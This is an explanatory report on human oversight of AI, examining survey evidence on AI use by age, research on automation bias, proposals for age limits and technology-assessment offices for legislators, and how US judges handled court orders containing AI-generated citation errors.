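In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults about AI. Two-thirds of those under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Daily use was 31% in the younger group and 7% in the older group. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32.7% of all those aged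 16 to 74.

The gap is smaller among employed people, who include nearly all overseers. Gottfried and colleagues report that 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49, 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of older workers. Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with widely used office software, shows almost no age gap below 65. It was used by 17% of adults under 30 and 19% of those aged 50 to 64, possibly because many older workers will use a tool once their employer provides it, although the survey did not ask why people chose a particular chatbot.

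Tests of digital skill show a larger difference. In the first round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which most countries carried out in 2011 and 2012, adults solved problems using simulated email, web pages and spreadsheets. About half of 16-to-24-year-olds reached one of the two upper levels, but only about one in eight of those aged 55 to 65 did. The people in that older group are now around 70 or above. Today's 60-year-olds were in their mid-forties at the time, and many had used computers at work for years, so the older group's result is a poor guide to how they would do now. The OECD replaced this test in its 2023 round with a broader one of "adaptive problem solving". Older adults again scored lower, but the new test doesn't isolate digital skill.

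### Why surveys can't isolate the effect of age

A single survey compares people who differ in more than age. A 70-year-old interviewed in 2026 has lived 40 years longer than a 30-year-old and also grew up in a different era. Researchers therefore separate the effect of growing older (ageing) from the effect of being born in a particular year (cohort) and from changes that affect everyone at the time of the survey (period), such as the release of ChatGPT.

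Repeated surveys seem to offer a way out, and Pew has asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives these shares of US adults who said they had used it:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

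Very roughly, use falls by one percentage point for each extra year of age within a survey, and use at any given age rises by nine points each calendar year. Two explanations fit this pattern. In the first, growing older reduces use by one point a year, the passage of time adds nine, and birth year has no effect. In the second, growing older has no effect, the passage of time adds eight points a year, and each later birth year adds one.

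Both predict the same difference between a 40-year-old and a 41-year-old in the same survey, and the same nine-point rise between this year's 40-year-olds and next year's. Even following one person for a year doesn't help, because both predict a rise of eight points. The cause is an identity:

age = survey year − birth year

If yearly effects of *a* for age, *p* for period (survey year) and *c* for cohort (birth year) fit the data, then *a* + *k*, *p* − *k* and *c* + *k* fit exactly as well for any number *k*. The predictions of the two versions differ by *k* × (age − survey year + birth year), which is always zero because age is survey year minus birth year. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, however much data there is.

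Whether ageing or birth year causes the gap matters for policy. If ageing itself reduces AI use, today's young doctors will also fall behind once the general spread of AI levels off, and a hospital will have the same problem in 2050. If birth year is the cause, the gap will close as today's older doctors retire.

By 2026, ChatGPT use among Americans aged 50 to 64 was higher than it had been among adults under 30 in 2023. Pew changed its question in 2026, which may account for part of the latest increase, but use in the older group had already nearly doubled by 2025 under the old wording. About four-fifths of the birth years in that group were the same in 2023 and 2026, so new people entering it can't explain most of the rise. Turning 60 is also unlikely to make people take up chatbots. Most of the increase must come from the spread of the technology, which reached older people a few years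 after younger ones.

Longitudinal data, which follow the same people, can't remove the identity either, but they show who changes and what happened to them in between, such as a new job, a training course or retirement. *Age and Cognitive Skills* (Hanushek and colleagues, 2025) uses a German study that gave the OECD's literacy and numeracy tests to the same adults twice, about three and a half years apart. Average skills rose into people's forties and then declined, slightly in literacy and more in numeracy. Only people who used these skills less than average declined. Among white-collar and highly educated workers who used them often, skills kept rising past their forties. The study did not test digital skill or the ability to supervise AI, and people whose skills hold up may choose more demanding work. Even so, a comparable study of overseers would be far more useful than another survey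 of who uses chatbots.

### Does age affect judgment of AI advice?

In Pew's survey, 31% of adults under 30 said they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of those 65 and over. Much of that gap exists because most older people don't use chatbots. Among users, the shares are about 48% and 26%. These figures don't measure how often people are right, and an overseer with unfounded confidence is more dangerous than a hesitant one.

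Experiments that measure errors by age are scarce, and some of the most direct ones predate modern AI. In *Age Differences in Trust and Reliance of a Medication Management System* (2005), Geoffrey Ho, Dana Wheatley and Charles Scialfa gave younger and older adults a simulated medication task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The older participants relied on the aid more, were less sensitive to its failures and made more errors because of it, which is evidence of greater automation bias. In a companion experiment, however, older adults trusted the aid more overall but adjusted their trust to its reliability no differently from younger adults. The participants were also not professionals with decades of experience in the task.

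The results look different among professionals. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Feiyang Yu, Alex Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whether AI helped or harmed a radiologist's accuracy. In a mammography experiment, however, very experienced readers resisted wrong AI suggestions better than less experienced readers, though they still followed many of them.

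Experience can also make people reject good advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate. A 60-year-old supervisor might therefore miss fewer of an AI system's errors than a trainee but overrule more of its correct answers. A study that reports only how much people "trust" AI can't separate these two effects.

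None of these studies separates age from experience. A doctor who qualifies at 26 and practises without a break gains a year of experience with each year of age, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart, which is the same problem as with birth years. To separate them, researchers would have to compare doctors who qualified late with colleagues of the same age who qualified early, and there may be too few late starters in any one speciality.

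### Rival explanations

Age also comes with differences in access, time, incentives and training. A committee chair whose staff search, summarise and draft has less need of a chatbot than a junior employee who does this work alone. Senior doctors may spend more of their week managing other people than junior doctors do. Few institutions reward a 60-year-old for learning a new tool, especially one who plans to retire in three years. An employer could change all of these conditions without replacing anyone.

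Practice appears to matter in medicine even where AI plays no part. *Physician Age and Outcomes in Elderly Patients in Hospital in the US* (Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the patients of nearly 19,000 hospital doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, about 10.8% died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or over. The difference disappeared among doctors who treated many patients. The study doesn't show whether older doctors had lost skills or had trained under older methods, but it suggests that regular practice can offset either.

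Members of Congress also tend to lack technical training, whatever their age. Nearly half of senators have practised law, while the Congressional Research Service counted ten engineers and five former software executives across both chambers. Replacing every senator with a 40-year-old lawyer would lower the average age by more than twenty years, but it would not add anyone who had built or tested an AI system.

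Age also explains little of why the gap has widened. Between 2019 and 2025, the average age of representatives rose by about four months and that of senators by one year. Over the same period, the length of task that AI systems could manage doubled about ten times on METR's trend. The average age in the House of Commons has stayed about the same for some thirty years, according to PoliticsHome's *Too Much, Too Young*. The European Parliament that negotiated the AI Act had an average age of about 50, eight years below the US House, yet the delays described earlier still happened. Older people may nonetheless find it harder to keep up when technology changes quickly.

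AI use also varies widely among people of the same age. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) describes lawmakers in their seventies who had never tried AI and others who used it every day. The evidence so far suggests that age is a fair predictor of whether someone uses AI but a poor predictor of whether they can oversee it.

### Age limits and younger overseers

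Supporters can defend age limits without showing that older people are bad at overseeing AI. Serious cognitive decline becomes more common with age, colleagues are reluctant to report it, and a fixed limit avoids arguments about individuals. Legislatures should also somewhat resemble the people they govern. In a July 2026 CNN poll reported by Roll Call, nearly six in ten Americans called it a "major problem" that a quarter of Congress was over 70. Younger members will also live longer with the results of AI policy, which may give them more reason to think about its long-term effects.

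Voters don't consistently act on that opinion. Several older incumbents lost primaries to younger challengers in 2026, but Political Wire's *Older Candidates Keep Winning* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that voters in many other primaries preferred the older incumbent. One reply is that voters can already impose an age limit through elections, but this works less well where seniority gives a district a reason to keep its older representative, and not at all for judges with life tenure.

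The main objection is that an age limit removes capable people along with incapable ones. Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut tested the cognitive abilities of 141 clinicians aged 70 and over who wanted to keep practising there, and found that 18 had deficits likely to impair their work. The result supports testing, since roughly one clinician in eight was a risk to patients, but it's a poor argument for compulsory retirement at 70, which would have removed about seven other clinicians for each one with such deficits. In 2020 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the hospital for age discrimination because it tested only older staff.

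US law protects most workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, but it allows some age limits on public office. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a Missouri rule that judges retire at 70. A limit for federal judges or members of Congress would probably require a constitutional amendment. North Dakota's voters approved an age limit for their members of Congress in 2024, but an earlier Supreme Court ruling bars states from adding qualifications for federal office.

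In July 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended a retirement age of 80 for the chamber's members. The limit would start at 85 in 2029 and fall by a year at a time, so that the chamber doesn't lose too much expertise at once. Attendance figures give little evidence that members in their eighties contribute less. Barber (2026), in *Written Evidence RAP0006*, reports that peers aged 80 to 89 attended 45% of the sittings open to them, compared with 44% for those in their sixties. But attendance doesn't measure competence, and the peers in poorest health may already have retired.

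Fixed terms would bring in new people without singling out older members. Ballinger, in *Written Evidence (RAP0014)*, prefers terms of perhaps 15 or 20 years for the Lords, though he accepts they would reduce its institutional memory. Joshi found that 29.7% of members were 40 or under in single and lower chambers with term limits, compared with 19% across all chambers, but countries with term limits may differ in other ways, including the age of their populations. A 15-year limit would not stop people from joining the US Senate at 60, and the average senator has served only about 11 years.

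Appointing younger people can make the training problem worse if they never have to leave. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Favors Younger Judges in Shift From Previous Democrats* (2024) reports that more than half of President Biden's appointees to the federal appeals courts, as of July 2024, were in their forties or younger. A judge appointed at 45 may still be deciding cases at 80, more than half a century after leaving law school. A hospital can avoid both the age limit and the discrimination claim by giving clinicians of every age the same test with planted AI errors. No court or parliament requires anything similar of its members.

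## Can legislators write rules for systems they do not use?

Some of the most senior politicians in the United States are deciding how to regulate AI with little or no experience of using it. In September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues at the news outlet Axios that they never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker and James Risch, who chair the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology legislation.

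The interviews were not a random sample, so they can't show what share of Congress avoids AI. Some older members use it heavily. Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, uses it "for everything", and Representative Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day. Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. But Mike Johnson, the 54-year-old Speaker of the House, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

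A few politicians weren't sure how to answer. Representative Maxine Waters couldn't remember, and Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Susan Collins mentioned AI that appears unasked in a Google search or on a phone. Two people with the same habits could answer differently depending on whether they count that kind of AI.

### How legislators and their staff use AI

Members of Congress who never use a chatbot may still depend on one through their staff. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes staff as the heaviest users. Representative Cleo Fields doesn't use AI at all, but his 22-year-old press secretary says it saves her three or four hours a week. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's summary of an amendment into the public record with the words "Claude responded"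 still in it. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions, so products made by companies that Congress may regulate can influence whom a committee hears and what it asks.

Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* estimates that about 3% of floor speeches are largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written statements that members add to the record. Detecting AI prose is error-prone, but the gap is large and makes sense, since few people read the written statements.

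State legislators often have fewer staff and use AI more directly. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota with no full-time staff, uses it for policy research, speeches and drafting bills. In Kansas, where no rules restrict lawmakers' use of chatbots, Representative Sean Willcott told a committee that AI had helped write his remarks about AI, according to Kansas News Service (2026). Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous poll in which most of the 40 Ohio legislators who replied used AI in their legislative work. The other 92 members didn't reply, and legislators who use AI may have been more willing to answer.

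AI use among state legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures survey described in the newsletter State of the Art. The true figure may be higher, because the survey relied on staff to admit their use. The number of legislatures with a formal policy on AI use stayed flat.

### What Congress allows its offices to use

Both chambers of Congress allow their offices to use Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, but only the House also allows Anthropic's Claude. The Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who is responsible for its security and supplies much of its technology, decides which tools may handle Senate data. In April, Hemingway (2026) said in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* that her office had approved three chatbots and was reviewing more than 40 other tools. It had not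 yet reviewed AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking plane tickets instead of only answering questions.

The restrictions depend largely on how sensitive the data are. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* describes a Senate policy from October 2025 with one tier for tools that handle non-sensitive data and another for those that handle official data. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that the Senate advises staff not to enter personal information or physical security details even into approved tools. The Senate has good reason to be careful. Hemingway testified that the Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements and behaviours directed at members, their families, staff and the Capitol in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 9,474 the year before.

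This caution makes oversight harder, because staff who help write rules for AI agents can't try those agents on their own official work until the review is finished. They can still experiment at home, since the approvals cover only Senate data.

Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, FedScoop reports, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the choices are sensible. House guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Most staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin, for example, requires AI training and carries out unannounced spot checks.

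### Is personal use necessary?

One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI "has to be someone who's a regular user". Pallone replied in a statement that "you don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". Senator Tim Kaine also thought he could legislate on AI without using it. He said he had read a lot about it and trusted his own judgment more.

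Pallone's comparison of AI to drugs works for the decision whether to regulate. Legislators learn about the harm drugs do from doctors, statistics and bereaved families, and they can learn about the harm AI does in similar ways. But banning heroin takes much less technical knowledge than deciding which new medicines are safe enough to sell, and Congress leaves that decision to the Food and Drug Administration. Most AI laws are more like approving medicines, because they allow a product under conditions. If the comparison holds, legislators need access to experts more than they need to use chatbots themselves.

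The only AI Kaine knew well was a tool that summarises email chains, and he said it often got them wrong. He may be right about the tool, but it's a poor guide to what the leading systems can do. Someone who uses those systems every week would be less likely to be surprised by their abilities.

Regular use can mislead too. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, though he admits the answers may not be entirely correct. Someone who uses a chatbot this way learns what it is like when it is helpful, but learns much less about how a bank's lending system treats people it turns down, or what a model might do for someone planning a cyberattack.

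Legislators also regulated AI before they could have used a modern chatbot. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so legislators with an interest in AI were probably overrepresented. The parties agreed on the urgency, but 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

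Four years later, when most respondents to the Ohio poll used AI, the parties were still divided. Federal regulation was supported by 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, while 40% of Republicans preferred to leave regulation to the states. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat changing sides would move the Democratic figure by almost seven points. Using AI is unlikely to end a disagreement about federal power, but neither survey can show whether it changes legislators' views, because neither compares users with non-users in the same party.

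Legislatures are taking up AI before their members are fluent in it. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) also describes a dramatic rise in parliamentary attention. Jacobson and colleagues counted about 150 AI bills that US states considered from 2019 to 2022. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 in 2026 alone. The two counts may define an AI bill differently, and mentions and bills are evidence of legislators' interest in AI, not their understanding of it.

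### Which parts of lawmaking need technical knowledge?

A law's definition of AI decides which systems it covers. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on a list of AI techniques that could be amended. Bar-Siman-Tov points out that the draft didn't mention generative AI, which produces text and images, because policymakers weren't yet thinking about it. The list did include deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, so it might have covered them anyway. But the next important technique might not have fitted the list, and the European Parliament rejected it. The final Act instead covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, a definition some legal scholars find too vague. In April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, the drafters needed someone who followed AI research, since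 using AI systems themselves would hardly have helped.

Numerical thresholds depend even less on everyday experience. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate that total as

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. A legislator could talk to both models every day for a year without learning either number. Nor does conversation reveal a known weakness of the threshold, which is that developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer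 on each question, and this doesn't count as training.

Some terms sound like plain values but raise a technical problem. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that the tools courts use to assess defendants before trial were free of bias. Suppose such a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would be arrested again if released. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those people, and 60% of the people it flags would be arrested again. By those measures it treats the groups alike, but it also flags 40% of the people in group A who would not be arrested again, compared with 10% in group B.

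| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, flagged | 30 | 12 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof that an imperfect tool can't equalise all these measures when the groups' underlying rates differ. An expert can tell legislators that "free of bias" has several meanings and that one tool can't satisfy them all. Choosing between them is a judgment about justice, and a legislator who has never used AI can make it as well as anyone. Idaho's legislators dropped the requirement after arguing over whether bias was a real problem and whether anyone could prove its absence. They unanimously passed a version that opened the tools' documents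 to the public.

The strongest argument for legislators being fluent in AI is that it helps them judge testimony. Laura Davis argues in the Washington Examiner's *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?* (2026) that legislators who aren't fluent can't tell when a lobbyist misrepresents what a system does or a vendor exaggerates its abilities. Davis co-founded an AI company and spends her weeks briefing and teaching legislators, so she has a stake in the argument, and the article offers no measurements. She is still probably right about some claims. If a witness said that chatbots no longer invent sources, a committee aide who had caught one inventing a bill would know to doubt it. But if a company's witness says that its tests found no dangerous abilities, a daily user is almost as helpless as a novice, because checking that claim takes the test records and someone who can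 interpret them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed such people. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972, and the office opened in 1974.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began when the head of a congressional committee asked for one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then set up an advisory panel of outside specialists and interested groups, wrote a draft and sent it to reviewers. The finished report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. This left the value judgments to elected politicians and made it hard for either party to accuse the office of taking sides. OTA produced about 750 reports, from quick responses to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands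 of dollars.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted a smaller government. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports arrived too late, since a full study often took more than a year. The complaint about speed would be stronger today, because AI could change a great deal during a two-year study. A revived office would have to publish short updates and correct them often.

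The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to rebuild the office and notes that six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

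### What other bodies do now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on OTA's old mission. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Unlike OTA, the team has no board of legislators from both parties to choose its studies and defend it when a report draws complaints.

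The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions on every subject, including AI. Its parent, the Library of Congress, asked for an extra $5.4 million to build an AI platform that would help the service analyse legislative data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would make the service's analysts faster, but it wouldn't necessarily give them more expertise in AI.

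Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, and a parliamentary committee chooses the subjects, so the researchers do not depend on a single party or minister. The office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched, which shows that technology assessment can take less than two years.

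The United Kingdom's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, established in 1989, is best known for its POSTnotes, which are briefings of about four pages. Its staff write them after interviewing specialists, then send them to outside experts for review. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the office published one on making machine-learning systems easier to interpret. A busy member of Parliament may read four pages, but a briefing that short leaves little room to work through a threshold or test a company's figures.

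### Does expert advice change laws?

OTA's supporters often point to its work on lie detectors. In 1983 the office found very little scientific evidence that polygraph tests worked for screening job applicants. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. The study gave a strong argument for the ban, but unions and civil-liberties groups were also campaigning for it, so nobody can say how much the study contributed.

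A 1984 paper on missile defence had less effect. The physicist Ashton Carter, writing for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported the paper. Congress continued to fund President Reagan's missile-defence programme, but gave it less than the administration requested.

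Experiments can separate the effect of advice from other influences on a bill. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Their towns became ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is good evidence that politicians act on research, at least when the policy is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it, but AI regulation is often expensive and contested.

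In an earlier experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff directly tested US state legislators' interest in AI policy. They emailed some offices expert information and others a story. The stories attracted about as much interest, measured by clicks and similar responses rather than votes. A report that explains a threshold well may therefore have to compete for attention with a memorable story about one victim. None of these results shows that an advisory office would produce better AI laws, but the Brazilian experiment makes it reasonable to expect some effect when politicians receive advice before they have taken sides.

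### Fellowships and company briefings

Fellowships bring technical people into Congress more cheaply than a new office would. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains staff who already work in politics. Training can help even experienced staff. A trainer of congressional staff told AEI that many of them have fallen behind because their calendars are full.

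Critics worry about who pays for AI fellowships in Congress. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had helped fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Horizon's main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would push Congress towards rules about extreme risks and away from everyday harms. Fellows don't vote, but they can suggest witnesses and draft questions. Kosar thinks such programmes do more good than harm, especially if fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself.

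Companies also brief legislators directly. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft attended the first, along with union leaders, civil-rights advocates and researchers. The senators who organised the forums later called for at least $32 billion a year in public spending on AI research outside defence, and left most decisions about regulation to committees. The companies may have influenced that result, but many senators already favoured research spending and disagreed about regulation.

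Company experts often know more than anyone else in the room, so excluding them would leave legislators worse informed. It helps to also hear from people with opposing interests. When Colorado debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed or criticised it in testimony, and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups spoke in favour. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. But the second bill restricted public bodies rather than private insurers, and users of the technology were divided, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the academics contributed.

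People with a financial stake can also provide accurate and useful criticism. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for bail insurers, was a central figure in drafting and amending Idaho's transparency law. Bail insurers lose business when courts use risk assessments to release people without bail. This gave Clayton a motive to attack the tools, but he was right that defendants couldn't check a secret formula.

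Independent expertise would make legislators less dependent on such allies, but the parties disagree about paying for it. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, support for increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Kosar adds that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members of either party want to argue for more.

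## Can judges weigh evidence and arguments made with AI?

Judges have to decide each case on what the parties present, so they cannot postpone questions about AI as legislators can. Lawyers now draft arguments with AI, parties offer its output as evidence, and judges' staff use it for research.

### How many judges use AI

The best figures on US federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges from 2 to 19 December 2025. The sample represented each type of court in proportion. Of the 112 judges who responded, 38.4% had never used any of twelve listed AI tools in their work, while 22.4% used at least one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, and only two judges said they used AI to make decisions.

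Converting the published percentages back into numbers of judges gives this picture:

| Type of judge | Sampled | Responded | Never use the tools at work | Use them weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Magistrate (assist the district courts) | 177 | 32 | 12 | 7 |
| District (preside over most federal trials) | 182 | 43 | 20 | 6 |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
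| All | 502 | 112 | 43 | 25 |

All six appeals judges who answered had used one of the tools, but six is too few to represent all 177 appeals judges, and Jaitley and colleagues treat their answers as anecdotal.

The overall figures are also uncertain. With 112 responses, chance alone could move the 38.4% share of non-users by about nine points either way. The 390 judges who didn't respond add more uncertainty. The share of non-users in the full sample would be 86% if none of them had ever used the tools, and 9% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to respond. The survey also left out judges on senior status, who include many of the oldest people still hearing cases.

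Judges were no surer than politicians about what counts as using AI. On a later question, 51% chose the answer "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools.

Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of the judges surveyed, and another 15.7% weren't sure whether they had been offered it. About three in four of those offered training had attended. Only 16.7% of district judges had attended, compared with 40% of magistrate judges, although district judges decide what expert evidence most federal juries hear. The survey measured AI use and training attendance, not how well judges can oversee AI.

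State courts seem to have been more cautious. In a 2025 survey of more than 400 state and local judges and court staff by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17% said their court used generative AI. About 70% said their court didn't let employees use AI tools for court business, and about three-quarters said it had provided no training.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published its first AI guidelines in 2024, mainly to raise awareness of the risks. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the second edition, released in October 2026, encourages judges to use AI and gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. The council also issued checklists for judges who suspect that AI created or altered a piece of evidence.

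### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers found errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion misreported the outcomes of three cases and included quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

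The judges explained what had happened only after Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. A law-school intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against the policies of both the judge and the law school. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

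Neals had previously told staff verbally not to use AI and now put the ban in writing. Wingate added a second, independent review of every draft and told staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited. Grassley praised both for admitting the mistakes and urged the judiciary to adopt stronger, permanent rules. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the courts' Administrative Office had let courts experiment with AI, told users to verify its output and warned against delegating judicial decisions to it.

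Misuse of AI was still among the main topics when the federal judiciary's leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. In November, the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit began to require human review of every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The 5th Circuit had proposed a similar rule in 2023 but dropped it after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for what they file. A rule about filings wouldn't have stopped either of the 2025 orders, because they came from the judges' own offices.

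### Would fluency have prevented the errors?

The judges' ages don't explain the two orders well. Wingate was 78 and Neals about 60, but the people who used the AI were a law clerk and a student. More experience with AI might have helped a little. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a clerk who wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. Someone who has seen that happen is less likely to trust the next memo. But Neals had already banned AI, so ignorance of the risk can't have been the whole problem.

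Ordinary checking, of the kind law clerks did long before computers, would have caught the errors in both orders. In New Jersey, it would have meant opening the cited decisions and comparing them with the draft. Confirming that the cases existed would not have been enough, because many of the errors concerned real cases. In Mississippi, it would have meant comparing the names with the list of parties and the quotations with the law.

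Spot checks are much weaker. Suppose a draft cites 20 cases and gets two of them wrong. A clerk who checks five at random will miss both with probability

(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55

so the draft is more likely than not to pass. Checking all 20 takes four times as long but finds both.

A judge who finds a brief convincing can still catch its errors by looking up the cases it cites. In 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge helping to manage an insurance case in California, was drawn to the arguments in a brief, looked up the decisions behind them and found that some didn't exist. He ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,000. But a state trial judge in Georgia signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on invented cases. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

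A judge can also ask lawyers to explain their own arguments. Peter Lauwers, an appeals judge in Ontario, says lawyers who relied passively on AI sometimes can't do so when judges press them (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Judges don't need to know anything about AI to use this test, and a lawyer who used AI well will pass it.

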